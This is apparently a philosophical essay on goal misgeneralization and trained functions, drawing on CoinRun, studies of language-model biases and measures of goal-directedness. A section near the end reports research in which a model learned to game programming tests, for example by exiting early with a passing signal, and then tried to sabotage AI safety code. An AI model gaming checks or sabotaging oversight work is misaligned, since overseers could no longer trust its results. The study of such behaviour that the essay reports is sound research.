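But moth populations evolve. Dark moths became more common as the trees darkened, even though no individual moth changed. A frozen network has no descendants unless engineers train it further or replace it. A closer biological parallel is a mismatch that arises during a single life. Some water fleas grow hard shells if they encounter chemicals that predators release. Growing a shell takes resources, which are wasted if no predators are around. As in CoinRun, early conditions shape an individual in a way that doesn't suit later conditions. In *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, Garson calls such cases developmental mismatches.

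In evolutionary traps, the animal's ancestors often had no experience that could have prepared it. Ancient beaches, for example, had no street lights. A model's training sometimes does include the relevant experience. The Monster Gridworld agent trained on short games was rewarded for picking up apples but never for picking up shields. Shah and colleagues say that training therefore contained the information needed to tell the intended goal from the unintended one. That information wasn't enough to make the agent learn the intended goal, because it lost little reward by collecting too many shields while monsters were nearly always there.

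The comparison is also misleading about which conditions are strange. For turtles, dark beaches came first and street lights are the intrusion. But engineers choose a model's training conditions, often as a substitute for the conditions they care about. If a flight school's simulator never included a crosswind, and its graduates couldn't land in one, we would say the school had trained them badly, not that they were good pilots in the wrong weather.

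### Broken, or in the wrong place?

Philosophers of medicine have argued about a similar distinction because it affects who counts as ill. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* quotes Jerome Wakefield's influential definition of a disorder. On this definition, a disorder is a condition that harms the person by the standards of their culture and occurs because an internal mechanism can't perform its natural function. A natural function is an effect that helps explain why the mechanism evolved.

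Mismatches are a difficulty for Wakefield's definition. *What are Mental Disorders?* considers the suggestion that the roving attention we now call ADHD was once an adaptive way of exploring, and causes problems only in places like modern classrooms. If so, there is harm but no dysfunction, and the definition implies that ADHD is not a disorder. Wakefield could accept this and say we are wrong to treat it as one. Garson, by contrast, argues that some mental disorders might result from developmental mismatches without any inner dysfunction.

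The diagnosis matters in practice because it suggests whether to treat the child or change the classroom. Engineers can similarly either train the CoinRun agent on levels with misplaced coins or use it only on levels where the coin is at the end.

Wakefield's example of a hard case resembles goal misgeneralization. A newly hatched gosling forms a lasting image of the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother, and follows whatever matches the image. Suppose the first thing it sees is a porcupine. Wakefield thinks something in the gosling is now dysfunctional, because the gosling would still follow porcupines if we put it back in its normal environment, next to its mother.

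Whether the CoinRun agent passes the same test depends on which environment we treat as normal for it. If we choose its training levels, it passes, because it gets the coins when we put it back in them. If we choose levels where coins can be anywhere, it fails, and its training is comparable to the encounter with the porcupine. Much of the disagreement about whether the agent has malfunctioned comes from this choice.

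Fagerberg and Garson think Wakefield is wrong about the gosling. They ask which part of it is supposed to be dysfunctional. The imprinting mechanism recorded the first large moving thing, which is its function. The image it produced arguably has the function of making the gosling follow porcupines, and it does that too. If Wakefield replied that the image also has a more distant function, to help the gosling follow its mother, we would have to say that goslings sometimes follow their mothers by following porcupines, which is absurd.

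This last objection doesn't apply to the CoinRun agent, which repeatedly got coins by moving right. Getting coins is therefore a better candidate for a distant function than following the mother is in the gosling's case.

Their general claim is a bigger problem for the gap reading. They hold that only the nearest effect in a chain is a thing's function. The heart's function is to pump, while circulating blood is the function of the whole circulatory system, and anything further along is merely a benefit. They also hold that anything that fails to perform its function is dysfunctional. If they are right on both points, the gap reading fails as it stands, because it requires a function that the agent doesn't perform even though nothing in the agent is defective. They would presumably say that the agent is moving to the right, as it should, but that this no longer brings a benefit it used to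 bring.

One of their arguments for this is that if keeping us alive were a function of the heart, it would also be a function of the liver and the lungs, and functions would no longer distinguish one organ from another. They also borrow a point about repairs from the philosopher David Buller. If the function of every engine part were to make the car go, every engine part in a stalled car would be failing, and a mechanic might waste time replacing a working crankshaft.

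Both arguments are persuasive about parts, but the CoinRun agent isn't one of several organs in a larger body. A defender of the gap reading could say that moving right is the function of one disposition in the agent, while getting coins is the function of the whole agent, just as circulation is the function of the whole circulatory system. Fagerberg and Garson might reply that getting a coin also depends on where the coin is, which isn't part of the agent. But then it is hard to see how catching prey could be a function of anything in a predator, because that depends on where the prey is.

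Garson and Fagerberg also explain apparent failures without appealing to dysfunction. Garson once used an unplugged toaster as an example of something that can't perform its function although it isn't broken. He and Fagerberg now say that a toaster's function is to heat up when it has electricity and someone presses the lever, so an unplugged toaster that stays cold is doing what it should. They call this a response function and say that it fails only if the signal occurs without the response or the response occurs without the signal.

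The idea can be applied to CoinRun in two ways, with conflicting results. If the agent's function is to move right when the coin is at the right-hand end, then an agent that runs right past a misplaced coin is dysfunctional, because it responds without the signal. But if its function is simply to move right, nothing has failed. The second description fits the training better. Training can select for a condition like "when the coin is at the end" only if it includes cases where the condition doesn't hold and the agent does better by not responding. CoinRun's training included no such cases. Monster Gridworld agents that trained on longer games experienced stretches without monsters, so there is a basis for saying that their function was to collect shields when monsters were around.

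Fagerberg and Garson report that Millikan separates failing to perform a function from malfunctioning, a distinction they reject. She does so because many sound traits depend on environmental conditions that aren't always present. Her usage is more convenient for describing models, as it lets us say that the CoinRun agent fails at something without implying that it is broken. Still, both sides could agree on the facts. Anyone who prefers to call getting coins a "selected effect" instead of a function can restate the gap reading in those terms without changing the history or behaviour it describes.

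### Davies's objection

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies attacks the other half of the distinction by arguing that if functions depend on past selection, nothing can malfunction. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts could pump, so the kind of thing that selection favoured is a heart that can pump. A heart that can't pump doesn't belong to that kind and therefore doesn't have the function, and something without a function can't fail to perform it.

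A partial reply is that a thing might need the ability only at the start. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then stopped would still count as a heart, so its failure would be a malfunction. This reply doesn't help with a heart that was defective from birth.

A fuller reply defines the kind by descent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure from Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg for deciding whether a trait has a given function. The first step is to trace the trait's lineage through the mechanisms of inheritance, and the second is to divide that lineage wherever selection for the effect in question started or stopped. A trait has the function if it falls within a stretch where there was such selection, even if it cannot produce the effect itself. There probably also needs to be some limit on how deformed a thing can be, since a shapeless lump of tissue is not a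 heart just because it grew where a heart should have. This limit will be vague, as the limits of most biological kinds are.

Models can malfunction in this sense too. Suppose copying the CoinRun agent's file corrupts some of its weights, and the copy walks into walls even in the training levels. The copy has lost an ability that the original gained in training, and restoring the original file would repair it. Davies's reasoning implies that the corrupted copy hasn't malfunctioned because it has no function, whereas the reply from descent counts it as malfunctioning because it was copied from weights that training shaped for getting coins.

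The original agent, by contrast, still has the disposition that training favoured. Davies's argument excludes things that have lost the favoured property, so it doesn't exclude this agent. Even if he is right that nothing with a selected function can malfunction, the CoinRun agent could still be a case of mismatch, which is all the gap reading requires.

### Models built for deployment

Many engineers would find this too lenient. They train a model to use it somewhere, and if it doesn't work there, they call it defective, even if it still does well in training. A bridge that collapses under its first lorry was defective from the day it opened, though it may have carried bicycles safely for years.

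Capraru's theory of function gives some support to this view, because it covers both organs and artefacts. It says that a thing has a function when the explanation of how it came to exist makes it subject to a standard. The standard is that it produce some effect and thereby contribute to the "homestates" of whatever produced it. A homestate is a state that something tends to reach by adjusting to disturbances, as a homing pigeon gets home from many different places and despite strong winds. For an artefact, the relevant homestates are usually its makers'. If the makers of a coin-collecting agent wanted coins wherever they might be, then an agent that only runs to the right was defective before anyone moved a coin, and moving it only exposed the defect.

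This doesn't settle the matter for CoinRun, because Capraru also requires that a thing's predecessors contributed to their own makers' homestates, and that this contribution helps explain why the thing exists. The only predecessors of a newly trained network may be its own earlier versions, which never got a coin outside the training levels. The CoinRun researchers also wanted to produce goal misgeneralization, so an agent that ran past the coin was a success by their standards.

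Another argument that the agent is defective relies only on selection. If a training algorithm has the function of producing good policies, the agent may derive its own function from the algorithm, as the chameleon's green pattern does from the mechanism that made it. Millikan notes that such a mechanism sometimes has to work in conditions that are not normal for it, and its products may then lack the normal structure and be unable to perform their functions. Cofnas gives the example of thalidomide in the womb. The drug is a mismatch for the process of development and prevents a child's arms and hands from forming properly, so they can't grasp. Perhaps levels with the coin always at the end were likewise abnormal conditions for the training algorithm, and it produced a malformed agent.

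Whether this is right depends on why engineers kept using such algorithms. If they kept them because the resulting models worked in later use, then training data that resembles later use is plausibly one of the algorithm's Normal conditions, and CoinRun's training levels did not meet that condition. If they kept them because the models scored well on tests drawn from the same source as the training data, then nothing about the levels was abnormal. Both reasons have surely played a part.

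These standards apply to different things, so the same behaviour can meet one and fail another. Cofnas describes a housecat that learns to shake its owner's hand for a treat. The trick's function is to get the treat, and it succeeds every time. But the cat's learning mechanism evolved to connect eating with hunting, and it has failed to do that. Similarly, an agent can function as its training shaped it to and still serve its users poorly.

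Engineers can often check a model for damage by testing it in its training conditions. A corrupted copy of the CoinRun agent would fail this test, which the original would pass. But engineers can't use the same test to decide whether a model is good enough to deploy, because a model that has learned the wrong goal also passes.

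## Can knowledge of the trained function predict behaviour after a shift?

Tests in a model's training conditions may not reveal a wrong goal, so engineers need another way to predict what the model will do in other conditions. Knowing what training selected the model's behaviour for might help, depending on what else they know.

Let B be some behaviour in the new conditions, such as running past a misplaced coin. Let F be the claim that the model has a certain trained function, and let E be all the forecaster's other information. Then F helps with the forecast only if

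$$P(B\mid F,E)\neq P(B\mid E)$$

Someone who knows only that a file contains a neural network for CoinRun learns a lot from hearing that training selected it for getting coins. For example, they can expect it to jump over pits. But a person who has already studied the training levels and the reward rule learns nothing more, because we work out the function from those facts. For that person, the function is a summary of the training history, and its usefulness for prediction depends on whether it keeps the parts of the history that a forecast needs.

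### Equal records

Suppose engineers train two networks on the same CoinRun levels, and both learn to collect every coin, one by following coins and the other by running right. If a network's function depends on what training rewarded, the two networks have the same function and the same scores, so we can't predict from either which network will run past a misplaced coin.

A defender of the gap reading could reply that the two networks have different near functions, because training kept coin-following in one and running right in the other. That seems true, but we can't tell which near function a network has without first knowing its disposition, which is what we were trying to predict.

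The difficulty remains even with a much fuller description of the training. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes how a company trains Agent-3, a fictional AI system in a near-future scenario, including the training tasks, the mostly automatic scoring and a written specification of how the system should behave. Kokotajlo thinks the system might still plausibly end up following the specification, doing what its developers meant, following a distorted version of either, seeking high scores, or pursuing something that merely correlated with high scores. It might also pursue different goals in different contexts. He offers probabilities but describes himself and his colleagues as "extremely uncertain".

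Some of these candidates are very hard to tell apart during training. Kokotajlo distinguishes a system that tries to get reinforced from one that does whatever would have been reinforced if training were still going on. Nothing would lead the two to act differently until training stops or the system gets a chance to edit the code that scores it. He also notes, as an objection to the idea that the system will learn a proxy, that the intended goal would have earned high scores too. Since both goals would have the same training record, this gives no more reason for optimism than for pessimism.

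### A duplicate with no past

Millikan's accidental double of a person has a digital counterpart. Imagine that a faulty disk fills up with random bits that happen to match the weights of the trained CoinRun agent. On the etiological view this second network has no function, because nothing selected it. But if someone loaded it into the game, it would jump over the same pits and run past the same coins. An agent's training history H affects its later behaviour only through the weights W that training left behind:

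$$P(B\mid W,H)=P(B\mid W)$$

So the history is redundant for anyone who knows the weights and can work out what they do.

In practice nobody can read a large network's behaviour off its weights. Engineers can run the network on any input they like, but they have to think of the input first. Someone in that position can use the history as evidence about which weights training is likely to have produced:

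$$P(B\mid H)=\sum_W P(B\mid W)\,P(W\mid H)$$

The duplicate shows that a forecast doesn't need the history in principle, though the history could still be very useful. A doctor with a complete physical description of a patient wouldn't need a medical history either, but doctors still ask for one. The equal-records argument is a stronger objection, because it implies that even a complete history can leave the probability spread over weights that produce quite different behaviour after a shift.

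### Ten coins

A few observations after a shift can distinguish between agents when knowledge of their trained function can't. Suppose a forecaster is sure that an agent is either a coin-follower or a right-runner, and gives each a probability of 0.5. In ordinary levels the coin is at the right-hand end, so both kinds of agent always get it. However many of these coins the forecaster sees the agent collect, both probabilities stay at 0.5.

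Now the forecaster watches some levels with the coin in a random place. A coin-follower always takes the coin, while a right-runner takes it by accident with probability 0.3. If the agent takes n coins in a row, the odds in favour of the coin-follower are

$$\frac{P(\text{follower}\mid n)}{P(\text{runner}\mid n)}=\left(\frac{1}{0.3}\right)^{n}$$

| Randomly placed coins taken in a row | Probability that the agent is a coin-follower |
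|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.9994% |

With ten coins, the odds are about 169,000 to 1. If we assume the coin-follower misses 5% of its coins, the odds are still about 100,000 to 1.

This calculation doesn't use the trained function, which couldn't have helped because it is the same for both candidates. The result also doesn't depend on whether the ten levels came late in training or afterwards, as long as the weights didn't change while the forecaster watched.

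But the forecaster began with only two candidates, and somebody had to think of those. Ten coins wouldn't distinguish a coin-follower from an agent that follows anything round and shiny. Somebody also had to think of moving the coin rather than repainting the background or changing the enemies. Knowing that training rewarded touching the coin helps here, because it prompts us to ask what else was always true when the agent touched one, and the coin's position is an obvious answer. So the trained function might help us choose which tests to run even if it doesn't predict their results well.

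### Errors that next-word prediction predicts

A more impressive use of the function would be to predict an unexpected failure before anyone had tested for it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to do this for language models. Their approach, which they call teleological (from the Greek for "goal"), starts from the problem the model was trained to solve. For a language model, this is mostly autoregression, which here means predicting the next word of internet text from the words before it. They then ask what traces this training might leave when people use the model for something else. They compare these traces to human back pain, which biologists partly blame on a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

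One of their test tasks is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". Only one message fits a given coded text, so it shouldn't matter how likely that message is as a piece of English. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter. By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input is the one that maximizes

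$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong message, so the second has no effect. A language model decodes the cipher imperfectly, so several messages remain possible and the second factor favours the most likely one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that calculates the two factors, not that the model itself calculates them.

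In one of their examples, the correct message was that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Here is how this could happen, using invented numbers. Suppose the model's decoding of the letters gives "chanted" a weight of 0.9 and "changed" 0.1, but "changed" is 50 times more likely in such a sentence. Multiplying each weight by the word's relative likelihood gives 0.9 and 5, so the model should give "changed" a probability of 85%. If the decoding improves to 0.99 against 0.01, the products are 0.99 and 0.5, and "chanted" should get a probability of 66%. Better decoding reduces the bias towards likely text, but only perfect decoding removes it.

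To test the prediction, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some words with unlikely ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words of the second set to make a third. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues extended the tests from two models to five in the 2024 version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. When GPT-4 had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy fell from 83% to 2% as the answers became less likely.

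They also predicted that models would do worse at rare tasks than at common ones of equal difficulty. A shift cipher can use any of 25 shifts, but internet text mostly uses shifts of 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of these three shifts, and under 3% with any of the other 22. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. It sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which suggests that the gap for words isn't just because reverse orders are harder. These results fit the frequencies in a large sample of web text, where alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as its reverse, while the two orders for numbers were about equally common.

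The theory also correctly predicted that the likelihood of the input would matter less than the likelihood of the output, because a model can often handle an unfamiliar input by generalizing from similar ones. In most tasks, the input's likelihood made little or no difference. The clear exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, where a model can't work out the answer and must have encountered that particular person in training.

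Some predictions failed. Claude 3 formed acronyms about equally well whether or not the answers were likely, and it decoded some rare shifts well. Some of GPT-4's mistakes also produced less likely words. When decoding a message with a shift of 2, it turned "decision" into the much less likely "decryption". McCoy and colleagues think the instructions influenced this answer because they mentioned decoding.

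### Why this forecast worked

These predictions came from an analysis of training, but it isn't clear that they depended on knowing the trained function. The prediction about rare tasks needs only the frequencies in the training text and the fact that networks get better at tasks with more training on them. The prediction about likely answers depends more on what training rewarded, but McCoy and colleagues concede that any system that models the distribution of text would probably show the same effect, even if it didn't learn by predicting the next word.

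The predictions also only rank tasks by difficulty, without establishing how hard any task will be or that a model can't do it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) similarly argues that we can't predict the specific shape of a pattern in a model's answers, or why three models with different training should diverge, from next-token prediction alone. For example, Claude 3 and GPT-4 had both learned to predict text, but we could not have predicted from that which would better handle a rare shift such as 10.

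Still, McCoy and colleagues learned more about language models from next-word prediction than we would learn about the CoinRun agent from "getting coins". This is probably because next-word training scores the model's output directly. Each update raises the probability of a particular word in a particular context, so what the model does stays close to what training rewards. In CoinRun, the reward depends on an event many moves later, and quite different ways of moving can bring it about. A language model's near function is easy to infer from its training rule, but researchers discovered the CoinRun agent's near function only when they made the end wall permeable.

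When GPT-4 writes "changed" instead of "chanted", it produces likely text, as its pre-training favoured, but fails the user's task. The forecast succeeded by assuming that a near function would persist where nobody wanted it. On the gap reading, we can similarly predict that the CoinRun agent will keep moving right, but only after someone has discovered that it moves right.

### When models learn to reason

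Newer models have had much training besides next-word prediction, which makes their behaviour harder to forecast. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1. They thought the new training might remove the effects they had found before, but that o1 had probably also been trained on next-word prediction, which might preserve them. Their approach could have accommodated either result, so this was a weaker test than the original.

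The effects shrank but did not disappear. On the shift cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of most tasks, perhaps because they were too easy for it to reveal a difference. The researchers therefore made sorting harder by using lists in which every word began with "i", and o1 then did substantially better at sorting alphabetically than in reverse. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the messages were not highly likely.

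OpenAI didn't reveal o1's chains of thought, but it reported their length, which gave the researchers a measure of difficulty besides accuracy. The model was 100% accurate when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate with second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters.

The same problem affects attempts to find these effects in current models. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters in words, and their overall accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models were right every time in both conditions. The experiment didn't vary how likely the answers were, and with scores this high, any effect of likelihood would have been nearly invisible anyway. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a way of generating better instructions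 for models, found that these instructions helped more with rare shifts than with common ones, as we would expect if most of the remaining errors were on rare shifts.

Researchers disagree about how far such findings apply to the newest systems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a related dispute about failures that Apple researchers found in reasoning models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributed the failures to a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects reasoning models still mostly do what he calls approximate retrieval, something between matching patterns and reasoning. Everyone the magazine interviewed accepted that negative results, especially from smaller open models, might not hold for the latest products.

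McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimization a system has gone through. This is sensible, but it makes forecasting harder, because the forecaster has to know how much each kind of training contributed. If the forecaster learns this by testing the finished model, the forecast is based largely on those tests.

### The same cheat under two instructions

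The clearest evidence that a function can leave out something important comes from training that rewarded the same behaviour under different instructions. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, also called specification gaming. They gave a pre-trained language model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with a signal that its tests had passed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's own programming tasks, which they knew were open to such tricks.

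The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for an AI safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of attempts. This was another case of emergent misalignment, though it came from rewards for passing tests instead of examples of bad answers.

The researchers then changed one line of the instructions the model received during training to present cheating as acceptable. The tasks and rewards stayed the same. The model still learned to cheat more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75% to 90%.

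This technique is called inoculation prompting. A simpler experiment by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), shows how selective it can be. They fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. During training, they told the model that it always speaks Spanish. When they removed this instruction afterwards, the model still answered in capitals, but in English.

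One reason this might work is that training changes a model less when it already does what is rewarded. When the agent at the fork went right half the time, a rewarded step to the right raised its weight by 0.5, but the same step would add only 0.05 if it already went right 95% of the time. Similarly, if an instruction already makes a model speak Spanish, training has little left to change. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation. In the cheating experiment, the meaning of the instruction may also matter. Much pre-training text presumably links cheating with other bad conduct, and permission to cheat might weaken this link.

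If a function depends only on what earned the reward, both cheating models have the function of getting tests to pass, whether legitimately or by cheating. But they behaved very differently on other tasks. So a forecaster who knew nothing about the training except this function would have had no reason to expect the difference.

The function does not capture this difference, even if we say that training selected one model for cheating and the other for cheating with permission. The second model always had permission during training, so a general tendency to cheat would have received the same reward as a tendency to cheat only when allowed. The rewards cannot distinguish these two tendencies, just as they cannot distinguish "go right" from "go right when the coin is at the end". The instruction influenced which of several equally rewarded dispositions the model acquired. The training history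 therefore contained information that a forecaster needed and that the function, as a summary of that history, omitted.

The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work, so the size of the effect is hard to extrapolate to ordinary training. These choices don't weaken the comparison between the two instructions.

### The two halves of a task function

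Perhaps forecasts would do better with a notion of function that includes something about the present. Nicholas Shea offers one in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He says that an outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. The system must produce the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. The outcome must also be stabilized, meaning roughly that producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. (Deliberate design can take the place of the second condition.)

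The accidental duplicate of the CoinRun agent meets the first condition and not the second, but we should forecast the same behaviour from it. Butlin mentions an opposite case, DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games at a human level by Q-learning. It trained on each game separately and lost its ability to play one when it trained on another. It had succeeded at the first game, but that success would be a very poor basis for forecasting its next score there. When we know both the model's present disposition and its past success, then, we should base the forecast on the present disposition.

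The present half also has a problem, because robustness is relative to a range of conditions. The CoinRun agent gets coins robustly across different layouts and enemies, but not across different coin positions. If the relevant range includes misplaced coins, getting coins isn't a task function of the agent, so missing the coin isn't a failure to perform one. If the range includes only levels like those in training, getting coins is a task function, but we can't infer from this what the agent will do when someone moves the coin. We couldn't have used the task function to predict the failure in either case.

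Shea wanted task functions to help explain what a system's inner states represent, so this isn't really a criticism of him. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes broad agreement among philosophers that if an inner state represents something by mirroring its structure, the mirroring has to explain how the system succeeds at some task. The standard example is the rat's place cells, which are each most active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections, and on several models the rat's brain uses this network to find the shortest route to a goal. If so, we could predict that the rat will find routes it has never taken. But that prediction would come from the map now in its brain, and a prediction about a neural network could similarly come from its internals.

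Knowing what training rewarded is still useful when nobody has measured robustness. If training rewarded an outcome across thousands of different layouts, the agent will probably achieve it in a new layout too. But this history is only weak evidence about how the agent will handle kinds of variation that training didn't include.

### Where, in what form, and how competently

Knowing a model's trained function helps more with predicting where it is likely to fail after a shift than with other predictions about its behaviour. We can ask what its past successes depended on and whether the new conditions still provide it. The list of things that never varied in training is endless. CoinRun's levels, for example, always had gravity and exactly one coin. Knowing what earned the reward narrows the list to things that could have helped the agent earn it. In the same way, McCoy and colleagues knew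 to test unlikely sentences and rare ciphers, whereas someone testing a decoder would normally have varied the length of the message.

The form a failure will take is harder to predict, though predictions about language models are sometimes surprisingly exact. McCoy and colleagues changed a single word in each of their ordinary sentences, so that "a bridge of their own" became "a bridge of their owl", and encoded the result in rot-13. They predicted that models would restore the original word when decoding it, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so more often than they decoded the sentence correctly. GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and sometimes produced famous quotations instead. One message about a professor of humanities came out as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This fits the theory, since a model that gets almost nothing from the input can rely only on how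 likely the output is.

Models make the same kind of error on logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, where they often gave the stock solution to the original puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) rewrote 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers were obvious but the wording was similar. Every model did much better on the original puzzles than on these trivial ones. The familiar wording was largely to blame, since models could fail a trivial puzzle even when they could solve a problem with the same logic and a different story. Anyone who knew that the models had learned to continue text containing the famous puzzles could have guessed what the wrong answers would be.

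Knowing the trained function doesn't let us predict what the CoinRun agent will do after a shift, because its training rewarded running right, heading for the wall and following the coin equally. Nobody could have used the function to predict that a model that cheats on programming tests would go on to sabotage a safety project, or that a line of instructions would largely prevent the sabotage.

The third forecast is how competent the model will be while it fails. Knowing only its function doesn't help here, because a thing can have a function it can't perform, as a diseased heart does. Human ideas of difficulty are also unreliable, since models can solve a hard puzzle and then fail the trivial version. A better approach is to identify which skills the new behaviour needs and check whether the conditions for those skills still hold. For example, the CoinRun agent's jumping depends on the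 pits and enemies, which don't change when the coin moves. Engineers can therefore measure how well the agent jumps in ordinary levels and expect it to jump about as well in levels with misplaced coins, even though they can't learn from the ordinary levels where it is going.

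## Do accounts of a model's present goals do better?

Engineers who want to know where the CoinRun agent is heading could ignore its training and ask what goal it has now. Several accounts of goals take this approach, and some theories of function also don't appeal to past selection. To improve on the gap reading, an account should describe the CoinRun agent sensibly, allow that agents can make mistakes, and help predict behaviour nobody has seen yet.

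### Goals that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a low bar for having a goal. He thought we may ascribe goals to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, 2024). We take this stance when we expect a chess program to protect its queen, even though we know nothing about its code.

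The behavioral objective comes from the same line of thought. Langosco and colleagues took their comparison between goal-directed agents and goalless "devices" from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. MacDermott and colleagues describe that work as inspired by the intentional stance.

MacDermott and colleagues turn the idea into a score. They take a candidate goal, work out how agents of varying competence would pursue it, and find the level of competence that best predicts what the real agent does. The score is how much better this prediction is than assuming random actions. For a single choice between two actions, it is

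$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\beta}(d)\right]-\log\tfrac{1}{2}$$

where β is the level of competence and $\pi_\beta(d)$ is the probability that an agent of that competence would take the action d. Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives the cheese 80%, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

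We can apply this to an agent that always goes right at a fork. If the coin is always on the right, as in training, both "get the coin" and "go right" predict every move and score 0.69. If the coin is on a random side, "get the coin" predicts no better than chance and scores zero, while "go right" still scores 0.69. This describes goal misgeneralization well without any theory of function.

It allows for only some mistakes, however. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time still has the cheese as its goal, so it makes a mistake the other 20% of the time. But an agent that reliably runs past misplaced coins makes no mistake, because the goal that best predicts its behaviour is now "go right", and it achieves that goal. We can call its behaviour a failure only by referring to what its designers intended. The score doesn't even distinguish success from failure, since a mouse that always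 avoided the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

### Which goal?

A bigger problem is that many goals predict the same behaviour. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the region from one square to four and computed the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell as the region grew, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when an algorithm chose the goal instead, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares in the region, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves better than the true goal did. Someone watching CoinRun's training levels might similarly conclude that the agent wants coins at the right-hand end.

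Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this difficulty is very general. A mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not go for cheese that it could only eat later. Because we can always add another condition to a goal's description, they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On their view, a score only indicates how well some formal model fits the system. They also point out that the calculations soon become intractable when two mice respond to each other's choices, as agents in the real world often do.

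Their conclusion matters less for prediction than for metaphysics. Two descriptions of a goal predict the same behavior if they differ only about cheese the mouse will never encounter. When they predict different behavior, an experiment can sometimes settle which is right, as when Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent run through the end wall.

Until someone tests a proposed goal experimentally, it is easy to choose one to fit behaviour already observed. Langosco and colleagues proposed "move right" for an agent they had watched moving right, though for their purposes a plausible proxy was enough. Taken to an extreme, this approach gives any agent that behaves predictably the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by measuring goals over outcomes in the environment instead of the agent's own actions, but the researcher still has to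 choose the outcomes.

They also acknowledge that their score measures how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour on the distribution where researchers observed it, and that the score can change when the distribution shifts. They suggest that an agent's true goals might be the ones that keep predicting its behaviour across shifts. This is reasonable, but we could then confirm an agent's true goals only by observing it after a shift, and we wanted to predict its behaviour beforehand.

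*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in new environments from its past behaviour alone, assuming the agent is guided by a model of the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* adds that these results take the agent's goal as given and fixed. In goal misgeneralization the goal is in doubt, so predicting the agent from its behaviour is presumably even harder.

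### Goals inside the network

Perhaps a network's internals can determine its goal where its behaviour does not. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "purpose" for the job that an optimization process shaped a system to do, and "goal" for any objective that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, because its designer looked for something that would do that, but it has no goal because it does no searching itself. The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

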